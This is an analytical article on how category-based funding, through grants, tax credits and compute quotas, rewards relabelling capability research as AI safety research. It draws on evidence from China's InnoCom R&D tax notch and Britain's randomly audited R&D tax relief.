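# Relabelling capability research as AI safety research under category-based funding

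## How funding by category rewards relabelling

Relabelling, in research funding, means reporting work as part of a favoured category without changing the work. Firms and researchers can gain from it wherever a funder rewards a category, such as when a government gives tax relief for research and development (R&D) or a foundation makes grants for a fashionable field. Governments, foundations and AI companies now set aside money and computing power for AI safety research, which broadly means research that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. People who do other kinds of AI research therefore gain if they can describe their work as safety research. Economists have measured relabelling in some older subsidy schemes. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of the R&D that firms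 reported under one Chinese tax incentive, but nobody has produced such a figure for AI safety.

In an invented example, engineers at a laboratory that trains language models are writing software to make training cheaper. It skips text the model learns little from, and they expect it to cut the cost of a training run by a fifth. A foundation then offers grants of $2 million for AI safety research, and the laboratory's director applies. The director truthfully writes in the application that cheaper training will let the laboratory build more small models on which to test safeguards, and that the software will drop some abusive text along with the rest. The foundation awards the grant and lists another $2 million of safety research in its annual report. But the engineers write the same code on the same schedule, and the laboratory can now spend the $2 million it had budgeted for them on other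 things.

### Grants, tax credits and quotas

Funders have a legitimate reason to pay by category. Companies tend to underinvest in research when the costs come upfront and rivals can use the results for free, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this applies to exploratory AI safety research. Ideally, a funder would pay for the reduction in danger, but nobody can measure that, so the funder pays for work labelled as safety research.

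With a grant, the funder reads a proposal before the work starts and often covers the whole cost. The funder bases its decision on the applicant's own description of the work.

A tax credit returns to a company a fixed fraction of what it has already spent on qualifying work. In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a credit of 25 percent. Its approach, which ARI calls "expansive", would cover eight areas of work, including protection against attacks, alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), data privacy, and research on how people and AI systems work together. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, also propose a dedicated credit. They argue that it can make safety research profitable without making it unprofitable to do capability research, which enables AI systems to do more, or to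 do it more cheaply. If tax inspectors cannot tell the two kinds of research apart, the credit will make capability research more profitable as well.

A quota, or safety floor, is a rule or pledge that reserves at least a given share of a budget or of computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two examples. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A quota involves no payment, but it rewards relabelling by letting a company avoid cutting projects it prefers. For example, a company that has promised 20 percent and devotes only 8 can either take the missing 12 percentage points from those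 projects or find existing projects of that size that it can call safety research.

### Where safety research ends

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to cause harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes safety research from mainstream AI research by the kind of evidence each needs. Mainstream research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even by trying. If a system scores 99.9 percent on a safety test, the 0.1 percent of cases that failed are therefore more informative than the score.

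The training-efficiency project is capability research by either standard, but many real projects are harder to classify. For example, researchers still disagree about whether learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, is safety or capability research.

Honest safety research can advance capability as a by-product, which is called a capability spillover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes better methods for eliciting harmful capabilities from AI systems, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Testers need these methods because they could otherwise miss abilities that a model has. But the methods may also interest people who just want a more capable model, and the agenda warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

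Spillover from safety research into capability would remain a problem even if every label were correct. Gan simulates a regulator who sees a laboratory's split of computing power perfectly but must fix it before learning how safety research works. In one version of the scenario, this ignorance can raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.90 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability removes the whole increase, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive removes none of it. These figures come from an assumed scenario and are not a forecast.

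### Four explanations for a doubtful project

A funder who learns that a "safety" project has mainly made models cheaper to train may have run into any of four things.

The laboratory may have committed ordinary fraud by billing for researchers it never employed or describing experiments it never ran. Payrolls and invoices can expose these false claims.

Relabelling is harder to catch because the work exists and the laboratory did spend the money on it. Only the category is wrong, and often every sentence in the application is true. Relabelling can also begin without a plan to deceive. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, describes "safety by association", in which people treat research from safety teams or famous safety researchers as relevant to safety by default. A company that counts its safety spending by team could therefore relabel a project by moving it to a safety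 team. Safety-washing is the wider habit of presenting capability progress, or an organisation's ordinary work, as progress in safety, whether or not any funding depends on it.

Definitional gaming, unlike relabelling, changes the work, but only slightly. Suppose the foundation's call requires "an evaluation of harmful outputs". The laboratory adds an afternoon's test for abusive language to the end of the training-efficiency project, and the project now meets the letter of the call. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address both practices. They want to limit the computing power that companies use for capability work, so companies would have a similar temptation, but to keep work out of a category. They ask for a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe their activities to escape it.

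The remaining possibility is honest work that serves both purposes. The laboratory might have set out to find which training text teaches a model to deceive, and then discovered that the same software finds text the laboratory can leave out of training. The funder would then have received the safety research it paid for, along with a capability gain it may not have wanted. Closer inspection would not help, since an inspector would rightly pass the project. The funder instead has to weigh the safety gain against the capability gain. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises more reluctance about research that does harm as well as good.

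Public money can also be wasted even when every claimant labels its work honestly and correctly. A subsidy is meant to produce a real response, which is extra qualifying work. If a laboratory would have tested its models for safety at its own expense, subsidising the tests produces no extra work. Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research anyway, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* tries to predict which kinds they will favour.

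### How much a claimant will relabel

A simple model shows what sets the amount. A subsidy pays a rate s on each dollar that a claimant reports as safety research, and the claimant relabels an amount x. Disguising that much work costs c(x), because staff have to rewrite project descriptions, move entries between accounts and prepare answers for inspectors. With probability p an inspector catches a relabelled dollar, and the claimant then pays f on it, which includes returning the subsidy. The expected gain from relabelling is

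s·x − c(x) − p·f·x

A sensible claimant disguises the easiest projects first, so the marginal cost c′(x), the cost of disguising one more dollar, rises with x. Relabelling continues until one more dollar brings in no more than it costs:

s = c′(x) + pf

For example, suppose the subsidy rate is 0.2, c′(x) is 0.02x with x in millions of dollars, inspectors catch one relabelled dollar in ten, and the penalty is 0.4, twice the subsidy. The expected penalty is then 0.04 per relabelled dollar, so the claimant stops relabelling where 0.02x = 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, at $8 million.

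Vague definitions lower the marginal cost of relabelling, c′(x). If a call for proposals requires work that "contributes to trustworthy AI", the claimant only has to add a paragraph to the training-efficiency proposal. If the call requires a named hazard and a test of whether the work reduces it, the claimant has to add an experiment or lie. If vaguer wording halves the marginal cost to 0.01x, the claimant relabels $16 million instead of $8 million. The Chinese tax incentive required firms to operate in industries that the state encouraged, but Chen and colleagues judge that the industry definitions were so broad and vague that this was not a substantial hurdle. Vagueness also protects a claimant after an inspection, because the inspector has to show that the work lies outside the category.

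Weak inspection lowers p. With no inspection, the claimant in the example relabels $10 million. To stop relabelling at the same penalty, inspectors would have to catch half of all relabelled dollars. With these numbers, the wording of the definition affects relabelling more than inspection does, though heavy penalties could easily reverse that. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of what companies in the AI supply chain would spend on safety, avoids the problem by assuming perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to make audits effective. In the terms used here, pf is at least s, so x is zero.

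Chen and colleagues build a more detailed version, in which the risk to a firm depends on the relabelled share of everything it reports. The more real research a firm does, the less it risks by relabelling another dollar of other spending. If the same applies to AI companies, a laboratory with a large, genuine safety team can relabel more than a newcomer that has none. Relabelling also becomes less risky for each firm when every firm can claim a credit, because the authorities spread their monitoring over all of them.

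The equation also applies to quotas and grants, with some adjustment. Under a safety floor, s is what the company loses when it moves a dollar's worth of computing power from its preferred project to real safety research. For a grant that covers the full cost, s is 1, five times the rate in the example, but the size of the grant caps x.

### What each unit of real response costs

Let B be baseline qualifying spending, meaning what claimants would have spent on real safety research without the subsidy, and let R be the real response. The state cannot tell B, R and x apart, so it pays on all three. The public cost per unit of real response is

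s(B + R + x) / R

With s = 0.2, B = 100, R = 10 and x = 8, the state pays 23.6 for 10 units of new safety research, or 2.36 per unit. Without relabelling, it would pay 2.20 per unit. The table shows some variations, and its last column gives the cost as it would appear to a funder who assumed that all growth in reported spending was real.

| Design of the credit | Relabelled amount x | Cost per unit of real response | Apparent cost per unit |
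|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on all qualifying spending | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Pays on all qualifying spending | 8 | 2.36 | 1.31 |
| Pays on all, with a vaguer definition | 16 | 2.52 | 0.97 |
| Pays only on spending above the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pays only on spending above the baseline | 8 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

In a credit that pays on all reported spending, the baseline accounts for 20 of the 23.6 paid out, and relabelling raises the unit cost by only about 7 percent. It distorts the funder's information much more. Reported spending has risen by 18, so the scheme appears to cost 1.31 per unit, which is less than it would have appeared to cost without relabelling. This apparent cost falls further as claimants relabel more.

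Evaluators of real schemes often publish the inverse ratio, extra research per unit of public money. Scott and Glinert (2020), in *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)*, a working paper for Britain's tax authority, estimated it at between 2.4 and 2.7 for a British credit. This implies a public cost of roughly 0.4 per unit of extra research, far below the cost in the invented example, where the subsidy adds little research spending. But if the spending figures come from claimants' own returns, relabelled spending is counted as extra research, and the scheme looks more effective than it is.

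A funder could save money by no longer paying for the baseline, and the table shows how much. It also shows that relabelling raises the cost by 80 percent under such a design, an increase the apparent figure does not reflect. The American research tax credit was meant to reward only additional research, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* concludes that it has not succeeded and that it targets such research no better than a flat credit would.

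Under ARI's proposal for AI, a company would have to exceed a baseline, its previous year's spending on AI security research. If only the excess earns the credit, a company can relabel existing projects a few at a time, although each year's relabelling raises the next year's baseline. If exceeding the baseline earns the credit on the whole amount, the rule creates a notch, a threshold where a small increase in reported spending brings a large gain. A company slightly short of the baseline in December would then have a strong incentive to make up the difference by relabelling spending from another budget.

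### Where the freed money goes

Money is fungible, so a subsidy for relabelled work in effect pays for whatever the claimant does with the budget it frees. In the numerical example, the laboratory receives $23.6 million and spends $10 million more on safety research, which leaves $13.6 million, less about $1 million for disguise and expected penalties. The laboratory may spend this on salaries or lower prices, but a business that earns its money by building more capable models will probably put a good part of it into capability research. Relabelled work brings in only $1.6 million of the subsidy. The larger part comes from safety research that the laboratory would have done anyway, so honest claimants free up money too. Relabelling frees more when a grant covers full costs, and the foundation in the opening example freed the entire $2 million for other uses.

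A company can move computing power between uses just as easily. In a registration statement quoted by Gan, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its supply as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. If a donor gave such a company chips for safety research alone, the company could use them only for that and still shift an equal number of its own chips from safety research to other work.

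Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models when funding for alignment research stops helping because part of the work speeds up capability. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the funded work tracks general capability. The fund has to raise safety knowledge to a required level before the leading developer's system becomes valuable enough to trigger a premature release. A large enough fund can do this if ρ is below a critical value, but above that value no amount of money is enough, because extra spending hastens the release too much for safety knowledge to catch up. The critical value is higher when release is still far off, and lower when funded work contributes strongly to capability. In a stricter version of the model, a very large fund is self-defeating at any ρ above zero.

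These results follow from assumed equations. Kapelko is also writing about honest research with two uses, but relabelling would raise ρ in the same way. The value of ρ for existing grants is unknown because the foundations, governments and companies that fund alignment research don't measure ρ.

### A yardstick outside the claimant's control

Reported totals don't show relabelling, because they count real and relabelled spending together. An investigator needs a measure of the work that the claimant doesn't write and can't easily alter, and the measure has to suit the misconduct. China's tax authority, for example, keeps records of invoices between firms and their business partners. Chen and colleagues point out that such records make it hard to invent R&D expenses from nothing. But an invoice for a computer shows that the firm bought one, not whether a researcher or a bookkeeper uses it,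 so the same records can expose false claims and miss relabelling completely. Detecting relabelling requires evidence about the content of the work, such as random inspections by people who understand the field, or independent recoding, in which people or software with no stake in the result classify the projects again and compare the outcome with the original labels.

AI companies have only begun to allow anything similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives figures on how it allocates its computing power and announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could see which jobs run on which chips, but they would still need a rule for deciding which jobs are safety research. If they relied on the company's own labels,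 the company would again be judging its own claims. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy for any rule to classify every activity correctly, so they would count doubtful cases as capability research and accept that these will include some harmless work.

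## China's tax cut for firms above an R&D threshold

The estimate of 24.2 percent comes from InnoCom, a Chinese programme that lets certified high-tech firms pay corporate income tax at 15 percent. Its main condition is R&D intensity, meaning R&D spending as a share of sales. Before 2008 a domestic firm paid 33 percent unless its R&D intensity reached 5 percent. Foreign-owned firms already paid between 15 and 24 percent, so they had much less to gain. In 2008 the government set a common rate of 25 percent for both groups and replaced the single threshold with three. Small firms, with annual sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), needed an R&D intensity of 6 percent. Medium firms needed 4 percent, and large firms, with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million), needed 3 percent.

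A firm also had to earn 60 percent of its sales from high-tech products and employ enough graduates and research staff. It had to apply, meet the conditions over three years and pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2021) focus on the R&D threshold. The other conditions were harder to enforce because firms could influence which products counted as high-tech and tax officials found it hard to verify who worked where.

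The threshold is a notch, since a firm that reaches it pays the lower rate on its whole profit. Suppose a large firm budgets 9 million yuan for R&D, exactly the required 3 percent of its expected sales of 300 million. Sales then come in at 320 million, so it needs 9.6 million yuan of R&D to qualify. If its profit is 7 percent of sales, the average in the Chinese tax data, the lower rate is worth 2.24 million yuan a year. The firm can qualify by moving 0.6 million yuan of travel and office costs into the R&D account. A large firm with an R&D intensity of 2.3 percent could spend the missing 0.7 percent of sales on worthless research and still break even.

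### How firms crowded above the thresholds

Chen and colleagues obtained tax records for 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year, of which 8 percent reported any R&D. They sorted the firms by R&D intensity and counted how many were at each level. Without a tax break, the count should fall smoothly as intensity rises, but firms bunched just above the threshold. Small firms did so only at 6 percent, medium firms only at 4 percent and large firms only at 3 percent. In survey data from before the reform, firms bunched at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned firms showed no clear bunching before 2008 and obvious bunching at 3 percent afterwards. A preference for round numbers would not vary with a firm's size or change with the tax law, so the tax break almost certainly caused the bunching.

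Measuring the effect requires an estimate of what firms would have reported without the notch. The economists put firms into narrow bins of R&D intensity and fitted a smooth curve to the counts:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁dⱼ + … + βₚdⱼᵖ + γEⱼ + νⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of firms in bin j, dⱼ is the bin's R&D intensity and νⱼ is an error term. Eⱼ equals 1 for bins near the notch, where firms may have reacted to the tax break, and 0 elsewhere, so the bins near the notch don't affect the fitted curve. Extending the curve across those bins gives the distribution expected without the notch. The economists chose the range of excluded bins so that the number of firms missing below the notch matched the surplus above it. For large firms in 2009 the range began at 0.9 percent, so some firms appear to have more than tripled their reported R&D to reach 3 percent.

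The difference between the actual and expected distributions gives the average rise in reported R&D. For large firms in the affected range, the rise was 15.6 percent in 2009 and 24.5 percent in 2011. Many firms within reach of the notch stayed below it, including about half of the large ones in 2011, probably because the other conditions or the cost of certification deterred them.

Blomquist and Newey argued in 2017 that bunching alone cannot identify how strongly taxpayers respond to a tax, because the number who bunch at a threshold also depends on how many would have been near it anyway. A change in the rules helps because it shows the distribution without the incentive. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues therefore used large foreign-owned firms from before 2008 to help estimate the shape of that distribution, which changed the estimated rise for 2011 from 24.5 to 26.9 percent. They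 also tested the method on those foreign-owned firms at a made-up notch, where the correct estimate is zero, and got −2.6 percent. The method may be off by a few percentage points, but an error of that size could not explain the rise at large firms. It matters more for small firms in 2009, whose estimated rise was only 5.4 percent.

However, bunching alone cannot show relabelling, because a firm that hires ten engineers can report similar R&D spending to one that reclassifies ten clerks as engineers.

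### What happened to administrative expenses

Chinese accounting rules make relabelling easier to detect because firms report R&D under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a firm relabels travel as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues plotted those other expenses, as a share of sales, against R&D intensity and found an abrupt drop at the threshold for each size of firm.

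| Firm size and R&D threshold | Rise in reported R&D in the affected range, 2011 | Firms within reach that stayed below, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the notch, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 percent | 10.3 percent | 80 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Medium, 4 percent | 17.2 percent | 57 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Large, 3 percent | 24.5 percent | 50 percent | 0.8 percent |

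For large firms, the drop equals about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The economists found no drop when they tested each size group at the other groups' thresholds, and no significant drop in selling expenses. Firms also did not understate their sales, which would have been another way to raise their R&D intensity. In a VoxEU summary, the economists add that financial controllers at large Chinese firms confirmed in interviews that administrative expenses were the most likely source of relabelled R&D.

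This is good evidence that some relabelling took place, but weaker evidence of how much. The plot compares different firms on either side of the notch, and firms that choose to qualify may already spend less on administration. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues compared the average for all large firms in the affected range, including those below the notch, with the average they would expect without the programme. Other administrative expenses were still lower, by 0.33 percent of sales. That comparison assumes that, without the programme, expenses would vary with R&D inside the range as they do outside it.

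Even a perfectly measured drop in reported administrative costs could have explanations other than relabelling. A firm might have cut its office costs to pay for research, or it might have checked its books more carefully and corrected the label on genuine R&D that it used to record as administration. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from relabelling using the tax records.

The method can also miss relabelling. A manufacturer that moved factory engineers' wages from production costs into R&D would not change its administrative expenses. And if firms at every level of R&D exaggerated by a similar proportion, there would be no jump at the notch. Firms at every level had a motive to exaggerate, because China also offered a "super deduction", which lets a firm deduct more than it spent on R&D. International Tax Review's *R&D tax incentives* reports that in 2019 both the super deduction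 and the high-tech tax rate were in their eleventh year.

### Separating real from relabelled R&D

To turn the drop into a share of R&D, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides whether to qualify and how much of its reported R&D will be real. Real R&D costs money and disrupts the firm, but it makes the firm more productive later. Relabelling avoids those costs and brings a risk of punishment. If a firm relabels a share δ of its reported R&D, its expected cost per yuan reported is

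h(δ) = (e^(ηδ) − 1) / η

where η determines how quickly the cost climbs. The model has four other unknowns: the effect of real R&D on productivity, the average and spread of the costs of adjusting R&D, and the average cost of certification. The economists picked values for all five, simulated 30,000 firms and compared them with the real large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the R&D in the data. They then adjusted the values until the two groups looked alike.

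The estimate of η depends most on the drop in administrative expenses. The productivity gap between firms above and below the notch helps to determine the estimated effect of real R&D. Firms that stop just short of the notch provide some information about the cost of certification, since without that cost they would have had every reason to raise their R&D enough to reach it.

The estimate of η was about 6.8, which means that the marginal cost of relabelling rises steeply with the share of reported R&D that a firm relabels. It doubles by the time the share reaches a tenth and is five times its starting level at 24 percent. Firms that the tax break drew up to the notch relabelled 24.2 percent of their reported R&D on average, but a tenth of them relabelled less than 4.3 percent and another tenth more than 42.3 percent. The heaviest relabellers were mostly firms that found it difficult to expand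 real research. The average isn't an estimate for all Chinese R&D, since in the model only firms drawn up to the notch have a reason to relabel.

The programme also increased real R&D, by 16.4 percent at the median firm that moved to the notch. Doubling real R&D would raise a firm's productivity by 9 percent, within the range of 2 to 17 percent found in earlier research, mostly on richer countries. The estimated return would be lower using reported R&D, because relabelling other expenses, such as travel, as R&D doesn't raise productivity. Chen and colleagues think this explains why Chinese R&D had seemed to achieve so little.

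### A share of the total or a share of the increase

In the abstract of a November 2019 draft, Chen and colleagues attributed 30 percent of the increase in reported R&D to relabelling, but in the introduction they gave 30 percent as a share of reported R&D. The published figure of 24.2 percent is a share of all the R&D that these firms reported, including R&D they would have done without the tax cut.

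A firm might report 100 units of R&D to qualify, of which 24.2 are relabelled and 75.8 are real. If its real R&D has grown by the median 16.4 percent, it used to do 65.1 units. Its reported R&D has then risen by 34.9 units, and relabelling accounts for 24.2 of them, or 69 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. Still, the published figure may imply that relabelling produced most of the growth, even though it looks like a small downward revision of the old one.

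Without using the structural model, Chen and colleagues also estimate that among large firms in the affected range in 2009, reported R&D rose by 14.6 percent and real R&D by 9.0 percent, which would make about 38 percent of the increase relabelling. The range around the real R&D estimate is wide, from 2.2 to 16.5 percent, so the relabelled share is much less certain than the 24.2 percent figure suggests.

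The share of the total looks steadier. It falls to 23.2 percent with a different formula for the cost of relabelling, and to 21.7 percent if a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses was genuine. The quarter is an assumption, and the true fraction could be larger, which would lower the share further. The share could also be too low, because the drop at the notch is 0.7 percent of sales in the fitted model and 0.9 percent in the data.

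### When a notch beats an ordinary credit

Economists usually advise against notches, because a firm gets a large tax cut for the yuan of R&D that takes it to the threshold and nothing more for spending beyond it. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a credit like the American one, which pays 20 percent only on R&D above a base amount. The ratio of tax revenue lost to real R&D added was about 2.5 for InnoCom and 0.15 for the credit if nobody relabelled under it.

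The comparison reverses if firms relabel as much under the credit as they did under InnoCom, because the credit then costs more per unit of new research. In the simulation, firms were already doing about as much research as suited them, so they added very little in response to the credit. The published formula implies that real R&D rises by roughly 1 percent. Suppose it rises from 100 to 101.2, and the firm relabels enough other spending to report 133.2. The credit pays about 15 percent after tax on the 33.2 above the base, so the government spends about 5 units to get 1.2 units of new research. That is a ratio of about 4.1, well above InnoCom's. The two schemes cost the same per unit of new research when relabelling under the credit makes up 13.85 percent of reported R&D.

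A credit might attract that much relabelling because inspectors would have to cover more firms, whereas InnoCom's officials could concentrate on those that had applied for certification. This is plausible, but the authors assumed the amount of relabelling rather than observing it. When they instead gave firms the same relabelling costs under the credit as under InnoCom, none relabelled and the credit was much cheaper. Their result therefore supports concentrated inspection more than it supports notches. A credit with equally strict checks would do better, if the government could afford them.

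In the simulations, a threshold of 6 percent for large firms, with a tax rate of 17 percent, produced about as much real R&D as the actual scheme at a lower cost per unit. A higher threshold selects firms that are more productive and can expand their research more easily. But a bigger tax cut makes qualifying worthwhile for firms with few good projects, and these firms relabel more. With the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

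### Whether the programme was worth its cost

The usual argument for subsidising R&D is that it also benefits firms that did not pay for it, which is called spillover. Chen and colleagues estimate that without any spillover, InnoCom would reduce social welfare by 0.14 percent. Almost all of this loss comes from what firms spend on certification and what they lose through relabelling. In this calculation, the tax that firms avoid is mostly a transfer from the public budget to shareholders.

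InnoCom breaks even if a doubling of R&D by all research firms would raise each firm's productivity by 6.9 percent through spillovers alone. Other economists had earlier estimated a gain of about 20 percent, and at that level InnoCom raises welfare by 0.27 percent. This result assumes that the research InnoCom encouraged is about as useful to others as the research behind the earlier estimates. A subsidy can therefore be worthwhile even when about a quarter of the reported research is relabelled, provided that the rest is valuable enough to other people.

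Later work gives some reason to doubt that. Certified firms must own intellectual property as well as spend on R&D, and *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that InnoCom appeared to increase the number of patents while lowering their quality. Firms outside the programme could produce weak patents and sell them to firms that qualified for the tax break. A firm that buys a patent it has little use for in order to qualify is gaming the definition, and comparing expense accounts would not detect this. A later version of the research, *Mild Government Failure* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2023), puts the return on the subsidy at −19.7 percent. It attributes this to officials who can count patents but cannot judge their quality, and estimates that the return would be 7.8 percent if they could. The two teams measure different things, but if many of the patents were poor, the programme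 is less likely to have produced the spillovers needed to justify it.

In *Innovation versus imitation*, König, Song and colleagues (2022) modelled how Chinese firms innovated or copied one another between 2007 and 2012. When they allowed for firms that "fudge" their R&D, they estimated that fewer than 10 percent did so. They call this share moderate, but it may not be, since only 8 percent of firms in the tax records studied by Chen's team reported any R&D at all. The model's fit also improved when they assumed a selective industrial policy instead of fudging, so the better fit does not establish that firms were cheating.

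More recent research bears on the programme less directly. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese patents had become narrower and less innovative over time. This fits the concern about quality but could have many causes besides one tax break. Li (2026), in *Do Tax Breaks Actually Fuel Innovation?*, argues from fieldwork in advanced manufacturing that whether China's incentives reach the entrepreneurs who need them depends more on their design than on their generosity. The rules have also changed since the years Chen's team studied. International Tax Review's *Tax to the aid of innovation and entrepreneurship in China* describes 2016 guidance that altered the thresholds and promised closer supervision of certified firms.

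Evidence from direct subsidies suggests that closer supervision may help direct funding to innovative firms. Fang, Lerner and colleagues (2018), in *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, studied the anti-corruption campaign that began in China in 2012. Afterwards, a firm's record of efficient innovation had more influence on whether it received subsidies, and its spending linked to corruption had less. Subsidised firms also became more likely to innovate later.

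## Britain's R&D tax relief under random inspection

Chen and colleagues inferred relabelling from patterns in company accounts, without examining any firm's research. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), picks claims for R&D tax relief at random and audits the work behind them. In its first sample, HMRC found that companies were not entitled to 24.4 percent of the relief claimed under the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. This is very close to the Chinese relabelling share, but HMRC's figure also includes mistakes and fraud, and it covers all claimants, not just firms that raised their reported R&D to reach a threshold.

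### What the law accepts as R&D

The relief reduces a company's tax bill in proportion to its spending on R&D, and some companies with no tax to pay receive cash. Under the legal test described by HMRC (2023), a project must seek an advance in science or technology and try to resolve an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily work out. Work in the arts, humanities and social sciences does not qualify, nor does a project that only teaches a company what others in its field already know.

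Suppose a furniture shop hires developers to link its website to its stock records. The work may be slow, expensive and new to the shop, but it is not R&D if a competent developer could do it with known methods. If the developers had to find a way of keeping the records consistent that was new to their field, part of the project might qualify. The two projects could look much the same in the shop's accounts, since the main cost of both is developers' wages.

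HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives an illustrative example of a small restaurant. An adviser who knows little about the business asks a few questions and suggests that developing recipes counts as R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief, and the adviser keeps £1,600 of it. A year later, HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. This is relabelling, because the restaurant did develop the recipes. NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* describes a similar real case, found in a 2022 investigation by The Times, of a claim for creating a vegan menu in a pub.

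Advisers who take a share of the refund earn more from a larger claim, but the client remains liable if HMRC rejects it. Until HMRC restricted the practice, advisers could also have a client's relief paid into their own bank accounts. Over 90 percent of the claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud used such accounts.

Claims prepared by specialist R&D advisers were not much worse than the rest. In HMRC's first sample, 25 percent of their value was wrong, against 24 percent for other claims. In the second, the figures were 28 and 21 percent. Advisers may have done more harm by bringing in companies that would never have claimed on their own. The number of claims doubled from 43,665 in 2015–16 to 89,300 in 2020–21, though HMRC does not estimate how much of the growth came from advisers.

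### What the random samples found

Before sampling claims, HMRC estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 percent of the relief in 2020–21, or £336 million. It then chose 500 claims at random from small and medium-sized companies, and compliance officers audited each one in full. HMRC scaled up the results and added a separate estimate for large companies, which raised the figure to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. Inspectors who choose which claims to check learn mostly about the kinds they already suspect, whereas a random sample also covers claims that look respectable.

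HMRC has repeated the exercise each year. The table combines HMRC's figures with those for 2022–23. The total for that year comes from the National Audit Office, and the split by scheme comes from ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025). The R&D expenditure credit (RDEC) was mainly for large companies until 2024, when it absorbed most of the small-company scheme.

| Year | Small-company scheme | RDEC | Total |
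|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% (£1,038m) | 3.6% (£90m) | 16.7% (£1,127m) |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% (£1,203m) | 4.6% (£134m) | 17.6% (£1,337m) |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% (£652m) | 3.3% (£107m) | 9.9% (£759m) |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% (£347m) | 3.2% (£146m) | 6.4% (£493m) |
| 2024–25, projected | 11.0% (£253m) | 11.0% for small firms, 1.3% for large (£189m) | 5.3% (£442m) |
| 2025–26, projected | 11.0% (£131m) | 11.0% for small firms, 1.3% for large (£344m) | 5.3% (£475m) |

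The latest measured year is 2023–24, reported in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*. The total for that year plausibly lies between 3.8 and 11.1 percent, and the rate for the small-company scheme between 7.4 and 15.5 percent. HMRC says the small-company rate is not statistically different from the year before, so most of the improvement came between 2021–22 and 2022–23. At about that time, HMRC also began recording relief in the period it relates to, so the years before and after are not strictly comparable. However, this change seems unlikely to explain a fall from 25.8 to 14.7 percent.

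The amounts in pounds are less reliable than the percentages. HMRC has cut its estimate of the small-company scheme's 2023–24 cost from £3.26 billion to £2.34 billion. On the lower figure, an error rate of 11.1 percent would come to about £260 million instead of £347 million. The BBC's *Error and fraud in business tax schemes cost £4.1bn* used projections for the last two years in its total for losses since 2020. Replacing them with the later sample results gives a total of about £3.7 billion.

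HMRC's earlier projections were too pessimistic. It had expected error and fraud of 13.3 percent in 2022–23 and 7.8 percent in 2023–24, but the samples showed 9.9 and 6.4 percent. The 5.3 percent for the two most recent years is also a projection, and it assumes almost no further improvement among small firms. The National Audit Office reports that the government's chief auditor still qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because error and fraud in the R&D reliefs remained material.

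A sample of about 500 is also too small to give reliable estimates for small groups of claims. Among claims for less than £10,000 of spending, 78 percent of the value was wrong in the first sample and 37 percent in the second, although little had changed in between. For large companies, HMRC at first relied on past compliance results rather than a random sample. In 2026 it published the first estimate based on a random sample of their claims, which experienced caseworkers had reviewed from the paperwork.

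### How much of the error is relabelling

HMRC's "error and fraud" ranges from honest mistakes and carelessness to deliberate deception. To call a claim fraudulent, an officer needs evidence that the company intended to misrepresent its circumstances. Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of sampled claims, and those claims made up about 5 percent of the value or less.

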